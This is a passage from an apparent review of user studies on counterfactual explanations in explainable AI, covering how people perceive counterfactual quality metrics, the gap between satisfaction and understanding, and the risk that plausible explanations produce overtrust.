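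Computed scores are poor predictors of how people rate counterfactuals. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Overall, closeness to the training data had almost no correlation with perceived quality (below 0.1 in absolute value). The only significant correlation, 0.31, was with a score that compares the counterfactual's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

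For mushrooms, closeness to the data and the size of the change both correlated with satisfaction, while for heart disease no score did. The researchers interpreted the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't, the correlations have the opposite meaning.

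All 85 counterfactuals also came from VLK, which steers towards typical members of the target class. If few of them were badly implausible, the study could easily miss people's strong dislike of badly implausible counterfactuals. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, it could reliably detect only large correlations.

None of these studies met both requirements for isolating the effect of plausibility. The first is to compare pairs of counterfactuals that change the same features by similar amounts but differ in how well the values fit together. The second is to test whether the implausible ones lead people to worse predictions or plans.

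### Satisfaction is a poor guide to harm

People's ratings of explanations can't replace a test of their understanding, because satisfaction and understanding often diverge. Warren and colleagues had 127 volunteers predict whether an app would judge someone over the alcohol limit for driving. Those who had seen counterfactuals during training predicted better than those who had seen no explanations, but no better than those who had seen simple causal ones, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". Yet they were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more.

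*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found that its visual counterfactuals helped people understand the strategies of AI agents better than a rival method's did, but people were no more satisfied with them. The two methods differed in more than realism, so the gain in understanding can't be attributed to plausibility.

It is uncertain whether counterfactuals even improve people's understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four groups. One received no explanation, and the others received feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or counterfactuals with a range of values. Only counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. A range gives some of the information that explanation cards are meant to supply.

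The clearest warnings about harm are about explanations that people accept too readily. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which explanations did not improve people's knowledge and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Keane and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that left out sensitive features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more. Those explanations were not counterfactual, but a plausible counterfactual could reassure people in the same way, whereas an implausible one, such as a salary of −£5,000, at least alerts them that something is wrong. Kuhl and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether intuitive counterfactuals lead people to trust biased models.
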